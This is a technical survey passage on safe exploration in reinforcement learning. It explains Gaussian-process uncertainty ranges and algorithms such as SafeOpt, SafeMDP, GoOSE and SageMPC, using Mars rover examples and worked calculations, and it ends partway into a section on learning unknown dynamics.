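# Safe exploration in learning systems: guaranteeing performance and certifying that a task is infeasible

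## What safe exploration is and the terms it needs

Safe exploration means collecting data by acting, while keeping every action taken during learning within a safety limit. The subject belongs mostly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Such a system has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and a bad action that would only lose points in a video game can destroy a physical machine.

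The field's standard example is a Mars rover that must learn which slopes it can climb, and that nobody can fetch if it slides into a crater. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, simulated one using real elevation data for a patch of ground 120 metres by 70. Their rover starts on a flat area with a hill it cannot climb in one corner and a crater it cannot leave in another. It can fail by attempting a slope that is too steep, or by rolling down into the crater through moves that are each harmless but leave it no way back. When the researchers enforced only the slope limit, the rover soon got stuck. When they checked only that it had a way back, it drove across the crater's edge and eventually attempted a forbidden slope. With both checks on, it took at most 525 iterations to explore over 80% of the ground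 it could safely reach.

### States, actions and limits

A state describes the situation at one moment, which for the rover is the square of the map it stands on. An action is a choice available in that state, such as moving one square north. A reward is the number the system earns in a state, perhaps the scientific value of the rock samples on that square. A Markov decision process (MDP) combines states, actions and rewards with a transition rule, which gives the next state or the probability of each possible next state. The rule depends only on the current state and action, not on how the rover reached its square. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. The usual aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected value of r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

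A constraint function defines which states are safe. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, call this function g and require g(s) ≥ h in every state s the agent visits, where h is a fixed threshold. In their Mars rover example, g is the negative of the ground's steepness. The rover starts with a map of where its moves lead, but it has to learn g and the reward from noisy measurements. An MDP with such constraints is called a constrained MDP. Other papers reverse the sign and require a value of zero or less, which is equivalent.

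### Why exploration theory assumes that mistakes are reversible

Two classic exploration methods are epsilon-greedy, which occasionally takes a random action, and R-max (2002), which treats any unfamiliar action as if it gave the maximum reward until the system has tried it often enough. Proofs that methods like R-max learn efficiently tend to assume ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy can reach any other. Under that assumption, a bad move only wastes time, so a learner can keep heading for the states it has visited least until it has seen them all.

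Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when most physical systems violate it. A robot helicopter cannot take off again after a crash, and a skier who goes down into a valley with no lift cannot get back up. Terminology varies between papers. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls an MDP "communicating" if every state can be reached from every other, while *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reserves "ergodic" for a stricter property, that the agent returns to its starting state whatever policy it follows. Exploration proofs rely on the first, looser property.

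An irreversible change can be harmless, like stirring cream into coffee, an example from *On Reward Structures*. The paper calls an MDP recoverable if the best achievable long-run reward is the same from every state. By this standard, a rover loses nothing by descending a slope it cannot climb back up if the valley below is just as rich in samples.

More than a decade after Moldovan and Abbeel's complaint, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, still found that nearly all of learning theory assumes recoverable errors in some form. Some proofs reset the learner periodically. Others compare it only with what was still possible from wherever it ended up, so that a learner in a hopeless state scores perfectly from then on. To show why some assumption is needed, Plaut and colleagues use a two-action problem they call "Heaven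 or Hell": one action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and a learner with no other information cannot tell which is which. Their own way out is a mentor whom the learner can ask. (Impossibility results have a section of their own below.)

### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety as being able to get home. The rover explores under one policy until a recall arrives at a random time T, and then switches to a second policy that heads back to the starting state. The exploration policy is safe at level p if some return policy exists for which

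Pr(rover reaches home | explore until T, then follow the return policy) ≥ p.

The probability covers both randomness in the world and uncertainty about which world the rover is in, expressed as a belief over possible MDPs. Their paper writes δ for p. Most later work uses δ for the probability of failure, so a larger δ means more safety in their paper but less in most later work.

The paper gives counter-examples to simpler definitions of safety. A list of forbidden states fails because the same state and action can appear in both a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on how often the policy uses them. Knowing that a way home exists in every possible world is not enough either. If the route lies to the north in half of those worlds and to the south in the other half, a rover that cannot tell which half it is in cannot plan a safe return. Planning on the average of the possible worlds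 also fails. If a pass is permanently open in one world and permanently blocked in another, it is open half the time in the average world. A rover that keeps trying would get through in the average world, but never in the world where the pass is blocked.

Deciding whether any policy meets the definition is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that worked on every instance would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by encoding 3SAT, a logic problem, as a navigation task. Solving 3SAT means finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause has three conditions and is satisfied if at least one is true. In the navigation task, each clause becomes a crossing with three gates, each gate opens only if its condition is true, and the belief gives equal weight to every assignment of values. A return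 has nonzero probability exactly when some assignment opens at least one gate at every crossing, so a method for deciding whether a safe policy exists would also solve 3SAT. Optimising over all the safe policies is no easier, since it requires finding out whether there are any. This is a worst-case result, and the problem may well be easy on a particular terrain.

Their algorithm therefore searches a smaller set of policies. It replaces the belief with a single MDP that has the average transition probabilities, and adds a correction for each state and action,

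σ(s,a) = Σ E[min(0, P − E[P])],

where P is the uncertain probability of moving to a given next state and the sum runs over next states. The correction is zero where the possible worlds agree and negative where they differ, and a theorem in the paper shows that the corrected figure never overstates the chance of return. The planner first solves an ordinary MDP for the best way home from every state. It then solves a constrained MDP that maximises what the rover will learn while the lower bound on return stays at p or above. The rover takes one step, updates its map, and the planner starts again. Any policy that passes this test is safe at level p, provided the belief is right. Some safe policies fail it, which is the price of a problem that a computer can solve. In one of their grid worlds the correction was twice as large as it needed to be.

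The Martian test simulated 15,000 steps over an area of 2 by 1 kilometres, divided into 20-metre squares, and measured how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in map entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.62 s |

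The explorer with no safety requirement learned least because it quickly got stuck in a crater. An explorer that planned on the average world, with a nominal 0.98 probability of being able to return, also got stuck. Caution improved learning here, which is evidence against the idea that safety and learning always trade off. Among the cautious explorers, however, there was a steep trade-off. The best result in the table came from accepting up to a 30% chance of no return, which no mission operator would do. Guaranteeing return with probability 1.0 was impossible on this terrain.

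This is also a simulation of one area with one assumed climbing ability. Moldovan and Abbeel let the rover climb slopes of 5 degrees. Turchetta and colleagues, modelling the same rover and citing the same engineering guide, put its maximum at 30 degrees and set their threshold at 25. Murali and colleagues used 29. The algorithms take this number as given, so a safety guarantee is only as reliable as the number chosen.

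### A safe result and a safe learning process

Much of the literature on "safe reinforcement learning" offers a weaker guarantee than safe exploration. Methods for constrained MDPs typically make only the final policy safe, as Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. Some methods do control violations during learning, but only in expectation, so a crash can still occur when the average is acceptable. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, require all the intermediate policies to be safe too, as the term "safe exploration" should. They also rule out stopping the experiment just before something bad happens, since a car at speed, for example, can't be paused.

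The weaker guarantee is enough when all the learning happens in a good simulator, where crashes do no harm. Yang and colleagues want a stronger one because good simulators are rare for robots and road traffic, and because a policy trained in simulation still meets unfamiliar conditions once it is deployed.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) put safe exploration on the AI safety agenda by listing it among five practical problems concerning accidents. Its example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers can often hard-code such prohibitions, which works well for a helicopter near the ground. Amodei and colleagues doubted that this would work for a system running a power grid, where nobody can list every possible failure in advance. They also warned that cleverer exploration could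 do more damage than random exploration, because it may carry out a bad plan consistently.

### What the system may conclude from its data

To certify a slope it has never measured, a rover must start with at least one place known to be safe and some reason to think that nearby ground resembles the ground it has measured. Researchers put this knowledge into a model that predicts a range of possible outcomes instead of a single one. The model is well-calibrated if the range contains the truth. Yang and colleagues require this to hold always, for every state and action. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) requires it to hold for all states and actions at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

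Suppose the steepest safe slope is 25 degrees. A slope that the model places between 18 and 23 degrees is safe at every value in that range. One between 22 and 28 might be safe, and one between 27 and 33 is not. The pessimistic set contains what is safe under every model still compatible with the data, so it includes only the first slope. The optimistic set contains what is safe under at least one such model, so it includes the first two. Where actions have lasting effects, both sets include only actions that leave a way back. If the model is well-calibrated, the truly safe set contains the pessimistic set and is contained in the optimistic one.

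Algorithms that expand a safe set act only inside the pessimistic set and use the optimistic set to decide where a measurement would be useful. As data come in, the pessimistic set grows and the optimistic set shrinks, but the two need not meet. The rover cannot reach a safe plateau behind an impassable ridge, however much it measures on its own side. Prajapat and colleagues therefore guarantee finding only those safe policies that connect to ones already certified. If the model is badly calibrated, the method fails without warning, because the rover will certify slopes that are too steep.

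Almost every guarantee includes a tolerance ε, which is how far from exact the result may be. Its units differ between theorems, so its values can't be compared directly across papers. For Turchetta and colleagues, ε is the accuracy to which the rover learns the safety function. For Prajapat and colleagues, it is a margin that a policy must keep from the limits. For Murali and colleagues, it is the permitted loss of reward, ε = 2β̄/(1 − γ), where β̄ is the uncertainty at which exploration may stop. With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, the permitted loss is 200 times β̄.

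The failure probability δ is how often the guarantee may fail altogether. It matters whether δ covers the whole run or a single step. If each step had an independent 0.1% risk of failure, a run of 525 steps would fail at least once about 41% of the time.

### The questions, and what can count as an answer

Researchers in safe exploration face three recurring questions. The first is how many observations a guarantee requires and where they must be taken. The second is when a task is infeasible, either because no safe policy exists or because no learner could find one safely, and how to prove it. The third is which parts of a model engineers can discard or merge without losing the guarantee, since a model that slows down with every observation will eventually run too slowly on its hardware to control the system.

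The evidence on these questions is of very different kinds. A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions and no others, and some assumptions, such as a known limit on how fast the safety function can change, are hard to check from data. A computed proof, in which a solver produces a certificate that others can check, is equally strong but applies only to the equations the solver was given. Simulation allows many runs and fair comparisons, but it includes only what its programmers modeled. Experiments on physical machines include the friction and sensor faults that simulations leave out, but they usually consist of few runs. Even a hundred independent trials without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of about 3%. Records from systems in use show what happened under real conditions, but there is rarely anything to compare them with.

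A paper's experiments can also use different settings from those its theorem requires. The theorem of Turchetta and colleagues specifies how wide the rover's uncertainty ranges must be for safety to hold jointly over the whole run. In their Mars simulation, they used a fixed, less conservative setting aimed at safety in each iteration separately, and said so. The theorem therefore does not apply to that run, but the rover stayed safe, which is evidence for that setting on that terrain.

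## Theorems for an unknown safety limit

Safe exploration is easiest to analyse when the system knows what its actions do and only the safety limit is unknown. The Mars rover of Turchetta and colleagues is in this position. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) describes another example, in which a physician choosing electrical stimulation patterns for a patient with a spinal cord injury knows which pattern she is applying but not which patterns will hurt.

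Like the rover, she needs a safe starting point and some reason to expect similar choices to have similar effects. The theorems below model this similarity with a Gaussian process, and their safety guarantees depend on how wide its uncertainty ranges are.

### Gaussian processes and their uncertainty ranges

A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model that gives a mean estimate and a standard deviation for an unknown function at every input. It starts from a kernel k(x, x′), a formula for the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. With most kernels, the covariance fades as the inputs move apart. Suppose a system has taken n readings, collected in the list yₙ, each with noise of variance σ². If the mean was zero before any data came in, the new mean and variance at an input x are

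μₙ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₙ

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(x).

Here kₙ(x) lists the covariances between x and the measured inputs, Kₙ is the table of covariances among the measured inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance starts at k(x, x) and falls with each measurement, by an amount that depends on where the system measured but not on the readings. An algorithm can therefore calculate how informative a measurement will be before taking it.

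With a prior variance of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a single reading of 1 changes the estimate at that input to 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.10. At an input whose correlation with the first is 0.8, the estimate becomes 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.61. At an uncorrelated input, the estimate remains 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

The range of plausible values at each input is the mean ± √β × the standard deviation. If safety requires a value of at least zero, an input passes when the lower end of its range is zero or more. With √β = 2, the single reading is enough to certify every input whose correlation with the measured one is at least 0.90. With √β = 3, the correlation must be at least 0.95. A large β slows exploration, but a β that is too small makes it unsafe.

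Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, use the value

√β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

With this β, the true function lies inside the range at every input and in every iteration at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula has four ingredients:

- B is an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, which measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel. The kernel builds functions by adding up bumps, f(x) = Σ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ), and the squared norm is the double sum Σ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). If k(x, x) = 1, a single bump of height 2 has a norm of 2. Tall or jagged functions have large norms.
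- σ is the noise level. The noise need not be Gaussian, but extreme errors must be at least as rare as they would be under a Gaussian.
- γ is the information gain, the most that the readings so far could have revealed about the function if the system had chosen their locations as well as possible. With a smooth kernel it grows slowly, because each reading also covers the neighbourhood.
- δ is the failure probability for the whole run.

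A year earlier, Sui and colleagues had used β = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ), where t is the iteration number and B bounds the squared norm. For B = 1, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 5 after 30 readings, the newer formula gives √β ≈ 2.2 and the older one gives √β ≈ 627. In the single-reading example, 627 standard deviations would leave a range of about ±62 at the input the system had just measured. Both values are large enough for the guarantee to hold, so the improvement came entirely from better mathematics.

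Noise is the only source of randomness in this guarantee. As Berkenkamp and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the function, provided its norm is at most B. So δ accounts for unlucky noise in the readings, but not for a wrong kernel or a B that is too small. B has to come from outside knowledge, because no finite set of readings can rule out a narrow spike between two measured inputs. For a similar reason, Berkenkamp and colleagues fix the kernel's settings before the experiment starts. If an algorithm keeps refitting the kernel to data it chose itself, its ranges may no longer contain the true function. The section on controlled experiments covers what happens when the bounds fail in practice.

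### SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, looks for the best decision in a finite list while trying only safe ones. It maximises a function f that measures both reward and safety, and every decision x it tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h. Besides the kernel, SafeOpt needs a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much f can change per unit of distance d.

It starts from a safe seed S₀, a set of decisions that the user already knows to be safe, and repeats the following steps.

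1. Update the range at every decision. SafeOpt keeps only the overlap between the new range and the old one, so a range can never widen.
2. Extend the certified set. A decision x′ joins if some certified decision x has a lower end ℓ(x) high enough that ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. In other words, x′ is safe even if f takes the lowest plausible value at x and falls as steeply as possible on the way to x′.
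3. List the possible maximisers, which are the certified decisions whose upper end is at least as high as the best lower end in the certified set. Every other certified decision is worse than one that SafeOpt already has.
4. List the possible expanders. A certified decision is an expander if a reading at the upper end of its range would certify at least one new decision.
5. Try the decision with the widest range among the maximisers and expanders, and record the noisy result.
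6. Stop when every range on both lists is no wider than ε, and recommend the certified decision with the highest lower end.

Because the ranges never widen, the certified set never shrinks. The drawback is that once a range excludes the true value, no later reading can correct it.

The two lists distinguish SafeOpt from simpler rules. A standard optimiser such as GP-UCB always tries the decision with the highest upper end, whether or not it is certified, so it has no safety guarantee. Always measuring the most uncertain certified decision would be safe, but it would waste trials on decisions that can neither be the best nor help certify new ones.

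### What the theorem guarantees, and why

SafeOpt cannot promise to find the best safe decision overall, because that decision may lie beyond an unsafe stretch. Sui and colleagues therefore define what a cautious learner could reach. Suppose the learner knows f to within ε on a set S. It can then add every decision x for which some x′ in S satisfies

f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h.

Repeating this from the seed until no new points qualify gives the safely reachable region, R̄_ε(S₀). A learner that relies on the Lipschitz constant and estimates f only to within ε cannot certify any point outside this region as safe.

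The theorem assumes that L, B and the noise bound are correct and that the seed is safe. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following hold:

- Every decision that SafeOpt tries is safe.
- After t* measurements, the recommended decision is within ε of the best one in R̄_ε(S₀).

Here t* is the smallest t for which

t / (β_t γ_t) ≥ C(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², with C = 8 / ln(1 + σ⁻²),

and |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of decisions that a learner with perfect readings could reach.

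Safety follows by induction. Suppose every range contains the true value of f, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, and x′ joins the certified set because of x. Then f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. The seed is safe, so every point SafeOpt adds is safe too.

The second guarantee rests on a budget of information. A reading where the standard deviation is s adds ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²) to what the model knows about f, and γ caps the total. The width of a range is at most 2√β·s, so wide ranges mean informative readings. Adding up N readings at decisions whose ranges are all at least ε wide gives

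N·ε² ≤ C·β_N·γ_N.

For the usual kernels, βγ grows more slowly than N, so this inequality must eventually fail. SafeOpt always picks the widest range on its lists, so all of those ranges must shrink below ε. Then either SafeOpt can certify a new decision after the next reading, or the certified set already covers R̄_ε(S₀). Each expansion adds at least one decision, so there can be at most |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 stages, which explains that factor in the bound.

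### A worked example

Suppose a rover drives along a line from x = 0, and its true safety margin is g(x) = 1 − x/2. The ground is safe up to x = 2, but the rover isn't given this limit. Its readings of g are exact, but it has to allow for an error of 0.1. It assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is twice the true value.

At x = 0 the rover measures a margin of 1 and can rely on 0.9. The margin falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, so every point up to x = 0.9 is safe. The rover drives there and measures again.

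| Position of reading | Reading | Margin it can rely on | New certified boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 1.35 | 0.325 | 0.225 | 1.575 |
| 1.575 | 0.2125 | 0.1125 | 1.6875 |

Each boundary b leads to a new one at b + g(b) − 0.1 = 0.9 + b/2. The distance to 1.8 halves every time, so the boundary converges to 1.8 and never reaches the true limit at 2.

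The gap comes from the error allowance. At x = 1.8 the true margin is 0.1, so allowing for an error of 0.1 leaves nothing. In general, the boundary stops where the margin equals the allowance ε, at x = 2 − 2ε, so an allowance of 0.01 would let the rover reach 1.98. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the rover can reduce the allowance by measuring the same spot repeatedly, but halving ε at least quadruples the number of readings in the theorem's bound. Repeated readings don't correct a constant sensor bias.

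The Lipschitz constant affects the speed but not the destination. With L = 0.5, the true slope, the rover certifies everything up to 1.8 after one reading. With L = 2, each reading closes only a quarter of the remaining distance. Guessing too low is dangerous: with L = 0.25, the first reading would certify the ground up to x = 3.6, well past the point where it becomes unsafe. (The same example serves later to show how a rover can certify that a task is infeasible.)

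SafeOpt also needs a finite list of positions. If they are 0.1 apart, the boundary stops at 1.7, because the margin the rover can rely on there is 0.05 and the next position is 0.1 away. A finer grid brings the boundary closer to 1.8 but increases |R̄₀(S₀)|, which increases the theorem's bound. On the 0.1 grid, perfect readings would certify 20 positions. With the values of B, σ, δ and γ from above and the newer formula for β, t* is then at least 88,000. The rover in the example needs only five readings to reach 1.7. Its exact readings make that case unusually easy, but the bound is still too loose to use for planning an experiment.

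### Separate limits, and doing without a Lipschitz constant

Using one function for both reward and safety is awkward in robotics because an aggressive controller may track its target well on average and still overshoot into a wall. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore gave SafeOpt a performance function f and any number of separate constraint functions, each of which must stay at zero or above. They treat all of these as one function with an extra input that selects among them, so that the original proof still applies. The safety and optimality guarantees keep the same form, but the bound on the number of trials rises because γ must now cover several readings per trial.

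They also extended it to conditions the robot cannot choose, such as the weather or its battery level. A trial in one condition can then help certify settings for another. The safety guarantee requires at least one certified setting in every condition the robot encounters. If a condition has none, the robot has to stop and ask an expert.

In practice, engineers rarely know L. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most earlier methods for adding a critical parameter of this kind and for requiring a discretised domain. Berkenkamp and colleagues had already offered a version without L, which certifies any setting whose own range lies at zero or above for every constraint. This version keeps the safety guarantee, since it depends only on the ranges containing the truth. However, it is hard to prove that it will explore everything within reach. Berkenkamp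 and colleagues also suggest that a constant β may be enough in some applications, which limits the chance of failure in each iteration instead of over the whole run. (Their trials on a flying robot belong to the section on physical machines.)

### SafeMDP adds reachability and return

SafeOpt can try any certified decision at any time, as a physician can switch from one stimulation pattern to another. But a rover has to drive to each place it measures and be able to leave afterward. The Mars study by Turchetta and colleagues introduced the SafeMDP algorithm, which extends SafeOpt to this situation and assumes that every action has a single known result.

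A new state has to pass three tests before SafeMDP will visit it:

- The lower end of the range at some state that already passed, together with the Lipschitz constant, shows that the new state respects the limit.
- The rover can reach it in one move from the states that have already passed.
- From there, the rover can get back to those states by a route that stays within the limit the whole way, however many moves that takes.

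Suppose the rover in the one-dimensional example could drive right anywhere but couldn't drive left from any point beyond x = 1.5. The margin there is still positive, and SafeOpt would certify those positions. SafeMDP would reject them because they fail the return test.

Some limits depend on the direction of travel, since a rover may be able to descend a slope that it cannot climb. For each action, SafeMDP inserts an artificial state between the start and the destination and attaches the safety value to it. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

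SafeMDP has no list of maximisers because its goal is a complete map. It picks the expander with the widest range and drives there by the shortest safe path. The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every state along the way is safe, and that after a finite number of measurements the certified set contains R̄_ε(S₀) and lies within R̄₀(S₀). The definitions of these regions now include the reachability and return tests. The bound on the number of measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's, but it does not count moves. The drives between measurements can be long, because the most informative spot may be on the far side of the explored ground.

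SafeMDP needs less computation than the method of Moldovan and Abbeel because it determines what is safe separately from what the rover can reach. However, it cannot handle uncertainty about where an action leads. The expanders matter in practice as well as in the proof. In the Mars simulation, a version that ignored them and measured the most uncertain safe move stayed safe, but in the same 525 iterations it covered only a small part of the ground that SafeMDP did.

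### GoOSE expands only where the task needs it

Mapping everything is wasteful if the rover only has to reach a particular place. In the one-dimensional example, a rover that wants to visit x = 0.5 can go there after one reading, but SafeMDP would keep measuring near the boundary. SafeOpt has the same problem when the best decision lies well inside the safe region.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses this with GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), an add-on to an existing algorithm that does not account for safety. This algorithm, called the oracle, proposes a decision. If the decision is in the pessimistic set, which contains the decisions that the data already certify as safe, the system carries it out. If not, GoOSE takes safe measurements that are informative about the decision until it either enters the pessimistic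 set or drops out of the optimistic set, which contains the decisions that could still be certified. If it drops out, the oracle has to propose another decision.

Both sets use the Lipschitz constant L, but the pessimistic set uses the lower end of the range, ℓ, and the optimistic set uses the upper end, u. From a decision z, the pessimistic set extends to every x with ℓ(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0, and the optimistic set extends to every x with u(z) − L·d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0. Subtracting ε keeps GoOSE from pursuing decisions that it could never certify at its target accuracy. Both sets also apply SafeMDP's tests for reachability and return.

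GoOSE also expands the pessimistic set as far as the current data allow before it takes another measurement. In a chain of m decisions where the known lower bound at each one is enough to certify the next, SafeMDP needs m − 1 iterations to certify the whole chain, while GoOSE needs one.

GoOSE's worst-case theorem is no better than SafeMDP's. It guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − δ, and its limit on safety measurements has the same form, because the oracle's suggestions could force GoOSE to explore everything. Any reduction in measurements depends on the task and on the rule for choosing what to measure, so the evidence for it comes from simulations.

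The evidence comparing GoOSE with SafeOpt consists of regret curves, which show how far the decisions fell short of the best reachable one on average. The paper doesn't report how many evaluations each method needed to reach a given result. Turchetta and colleagues tested 40 random functions in one dimension for about 30 evaluations, and 10 in two dimensions for about 50. GoOSE's regret fell faster in both cases, and the difference was larger in two dimensions, where a safe region has more boundary on which SafeOpt can waste measurements.

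In 800 synthetic grid worlds, GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer samples than SafeMDP to find a safe path to a goal. A second experiment used 64 scenarios on real elevation maps from 16 places on Mars, and included SEO, a 2018 method with no guarantee of finding a path when one exists.

| Mars maps, relative to SafeMDP | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Samples until the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
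| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

SafeMDP cannot take a goal into account, so it was bound to do badly here. SEO is the tougher comparison, and GoOSE needed only modestly fewer samples. SEO's route also required far less travel, because SEO minimises travel while GoOSE minimises measurements. As in the SafeMDP experiments, the researchers fixed β, this time at 3, and certified decisions directly from the ranges, so the full theorem doesn't cover these runs.

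### Continuous ground and machines with momentum

SafeOpt, SafeMDP and GoOSE all work on finite sets of states or decisions, and their bounds grow with the size of the set. A real robot moves through continuous space and has momentum, so it can't turn back instantly. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) proved a guarantee for this case in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*. They assume a known equation of motion, ẋ = f(x, a), which gives the rate of change of the state x under the control input a. The constraint function, such as the distance to unseen obstacles, is unknown.

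Prajapat and colleagues use a looser measurement rule than SafeOpt's. The robot may measure at any certified point where the range is at least ε wide, not just the widest. This suits a vehicle, because the most uncertain point may be far away. The information budget still applies, since N readings with widths of at least ε satisfy N·ε² ≤ C·β_N·γ_N, as before. Prajapat and colleagues apply this inequality once to the whole run instead of to each stage of expansion, so the factor |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 disappears. The limit on the number of measurements is n*, the largest N that satisfies the inequality. With the figures from the example, the minimum for the bound falls from 88,000 to about 4,200, and refining a grid no longer makes the bound worse.

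The robot returns under its own control after each measurement, so nobody has to reset it. Before each measurement, it plans a trajectory of duration T that starts in a known safe set, passes through the measuring point and ends in the safe set, without leaving the certified region. The simplest safe set is a single state in which the robot can stand still. If moving between any two points of the safe set takes at most T_c, an exploration with n measurements takes at most n*(T + T_c).

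The theorem guarantees that the robot is safe at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ, and that it ends up able to visit and return from every point it could if it knew the true safety values and kept a margin of ε. The proof of the second part is by contradiction. Suppose exploration has stopped, but an optimistic trajectory still leads out of the certified region. Where the trajectory crosses the region's edge, the lower end of the range is exactly zero, and the upper end is at least ε because the trajectory is optimistic. The range is therefore at least ε wide at a point the robot could have measured, but exploration stops only when no such points remain. The argument uses only the width at the edge, so the robot can ignore most of the interior.

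The guarantee needs five assumptions:

- The constraint function has a known bound on its RKHS norm.
- The product βγ grows more slowly than the number of readings.
- The robot has a safe set that it can stay in and move around in, and that never shrinks.
- The region it can visit and return from has no degenerate parts, such as two areas that touch at a single point.
- Its controls can take it right up to the edge of the certified region and back, unless the time limit or a known constraint stops it first.

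The last assumption excludes some real systems. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can only swing anticlockwise. Once the pendulum is close enough to detect an obstacle, it can no longer avoid the obstacle. Cars, wheeled robots and drones generally meet the assumption.

Returning to the safe set after every measurement is slow, so the practical version, SageMPC, plans each measurement from the robot's current position while always keeping a certified route back. It returns only when it can't find an informative point within reach. Like GoOSE, it can head for a goal and stop as soon as no optimistic alternative is better than the best certified one.

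Prajapat and colleagues tested three methods in simulation: the original, SageMPC, and a version of SageMPC that also uses a Lipschitz constant. Each method steered a wheeled robot through 10 random environments, four times each. All three stayed safe in all 40 runs and explored everything they could reach. Replanning shortened the exploration, and the Lipschitz constant shortened it further. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers drew the constraint functions from a Gaussian process, the type of model that the robot used to learn them, and supplied the true Lipschitz constant. They also fixed β at 3 instead of using the theorem's value. Most importantly, the robot's equation of motion was exactly right, whereas a real rover's wheels may slip on sand by an unknown amount.

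## Theorems for unknown dynamics

In this setting, the system's safety limits are known, but it has to learn its dynamics, the rule that gives the next state for each state and action. For example, a rover on loose sand may have a crater's exact location but be unable to predict where it will end up if it tries to drive two metres forward. SafeOpt, SafeMDP and their successors don't cover this case.

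### Why a plan has to be safe under every possible model

A system with unknown dynamics can't be sure of reaching the place it wants to measure, and its prediction errors build up along the way. Suppose the model is wrong by at most e per step, and the gap between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most L in each step. After h steps, the system may be as far as

e(1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹)

from where the model predicted. With e = 1 centimetre, the possible gap after 50 steps is 10 centimetres for L = 0.9, 50 centimetres for L = 1 and 11.6 metres for L = 1.1.

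A planner that relies on its best estimate ignores these errors. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. The system exceeded the safety limit in both tasks when they enforced it only under the mean of a Gaussian process, but stayed within the limit throughout training when they enforced it under each of a set of sampled models.

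A plan must be safe under every model consistent with the data, and it must end in a safe set, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Otherwise, a car could respect all its limits for a two-second plan and finish a metre from a wall at full speed. If the system can't find a good new plan, it can fall back on finishing the old one and staying in the safe set. The old plan remains valid as data come in, because new data can only rule models out, and the plan was safe under all of them.

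### Early methods

Control engineers have long certified safe sets with Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl, that is lowest at a point of rest. If the number falls at every step from every state below a certain level, a system that starts below that level stays below it and settles towards the point of rest. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to dynamics learned with a Gaussian process. Data from inside the certified region make the model more accurate, which allows a larger region and a better policy. Yang and colleagues write that methods of this kind give larger safe regions than hand-designed safety filters, but that it remained unclear whether the region ever reaches its maximum possible size.

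Lew and colleagues (2020) split the task into two phases, with the system first exploring safely and then travelling to its goal. Their guarantee that it arrives assumes the goal eventually becomes feasible. Prajapat and colleagues object that nothing in the exploration phase guarantees that uncertainty will fall. If uncertainty doesn't fall, the system could stay safe forever without setting off for its goal.

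### Maximum safe dynamics learning

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* was written to close this gap, and Prajapat and colleagues believe that it contains the first proof to do so without resets. The system follows

x(k+1) = f*(x(k), u(k)) + η(k),

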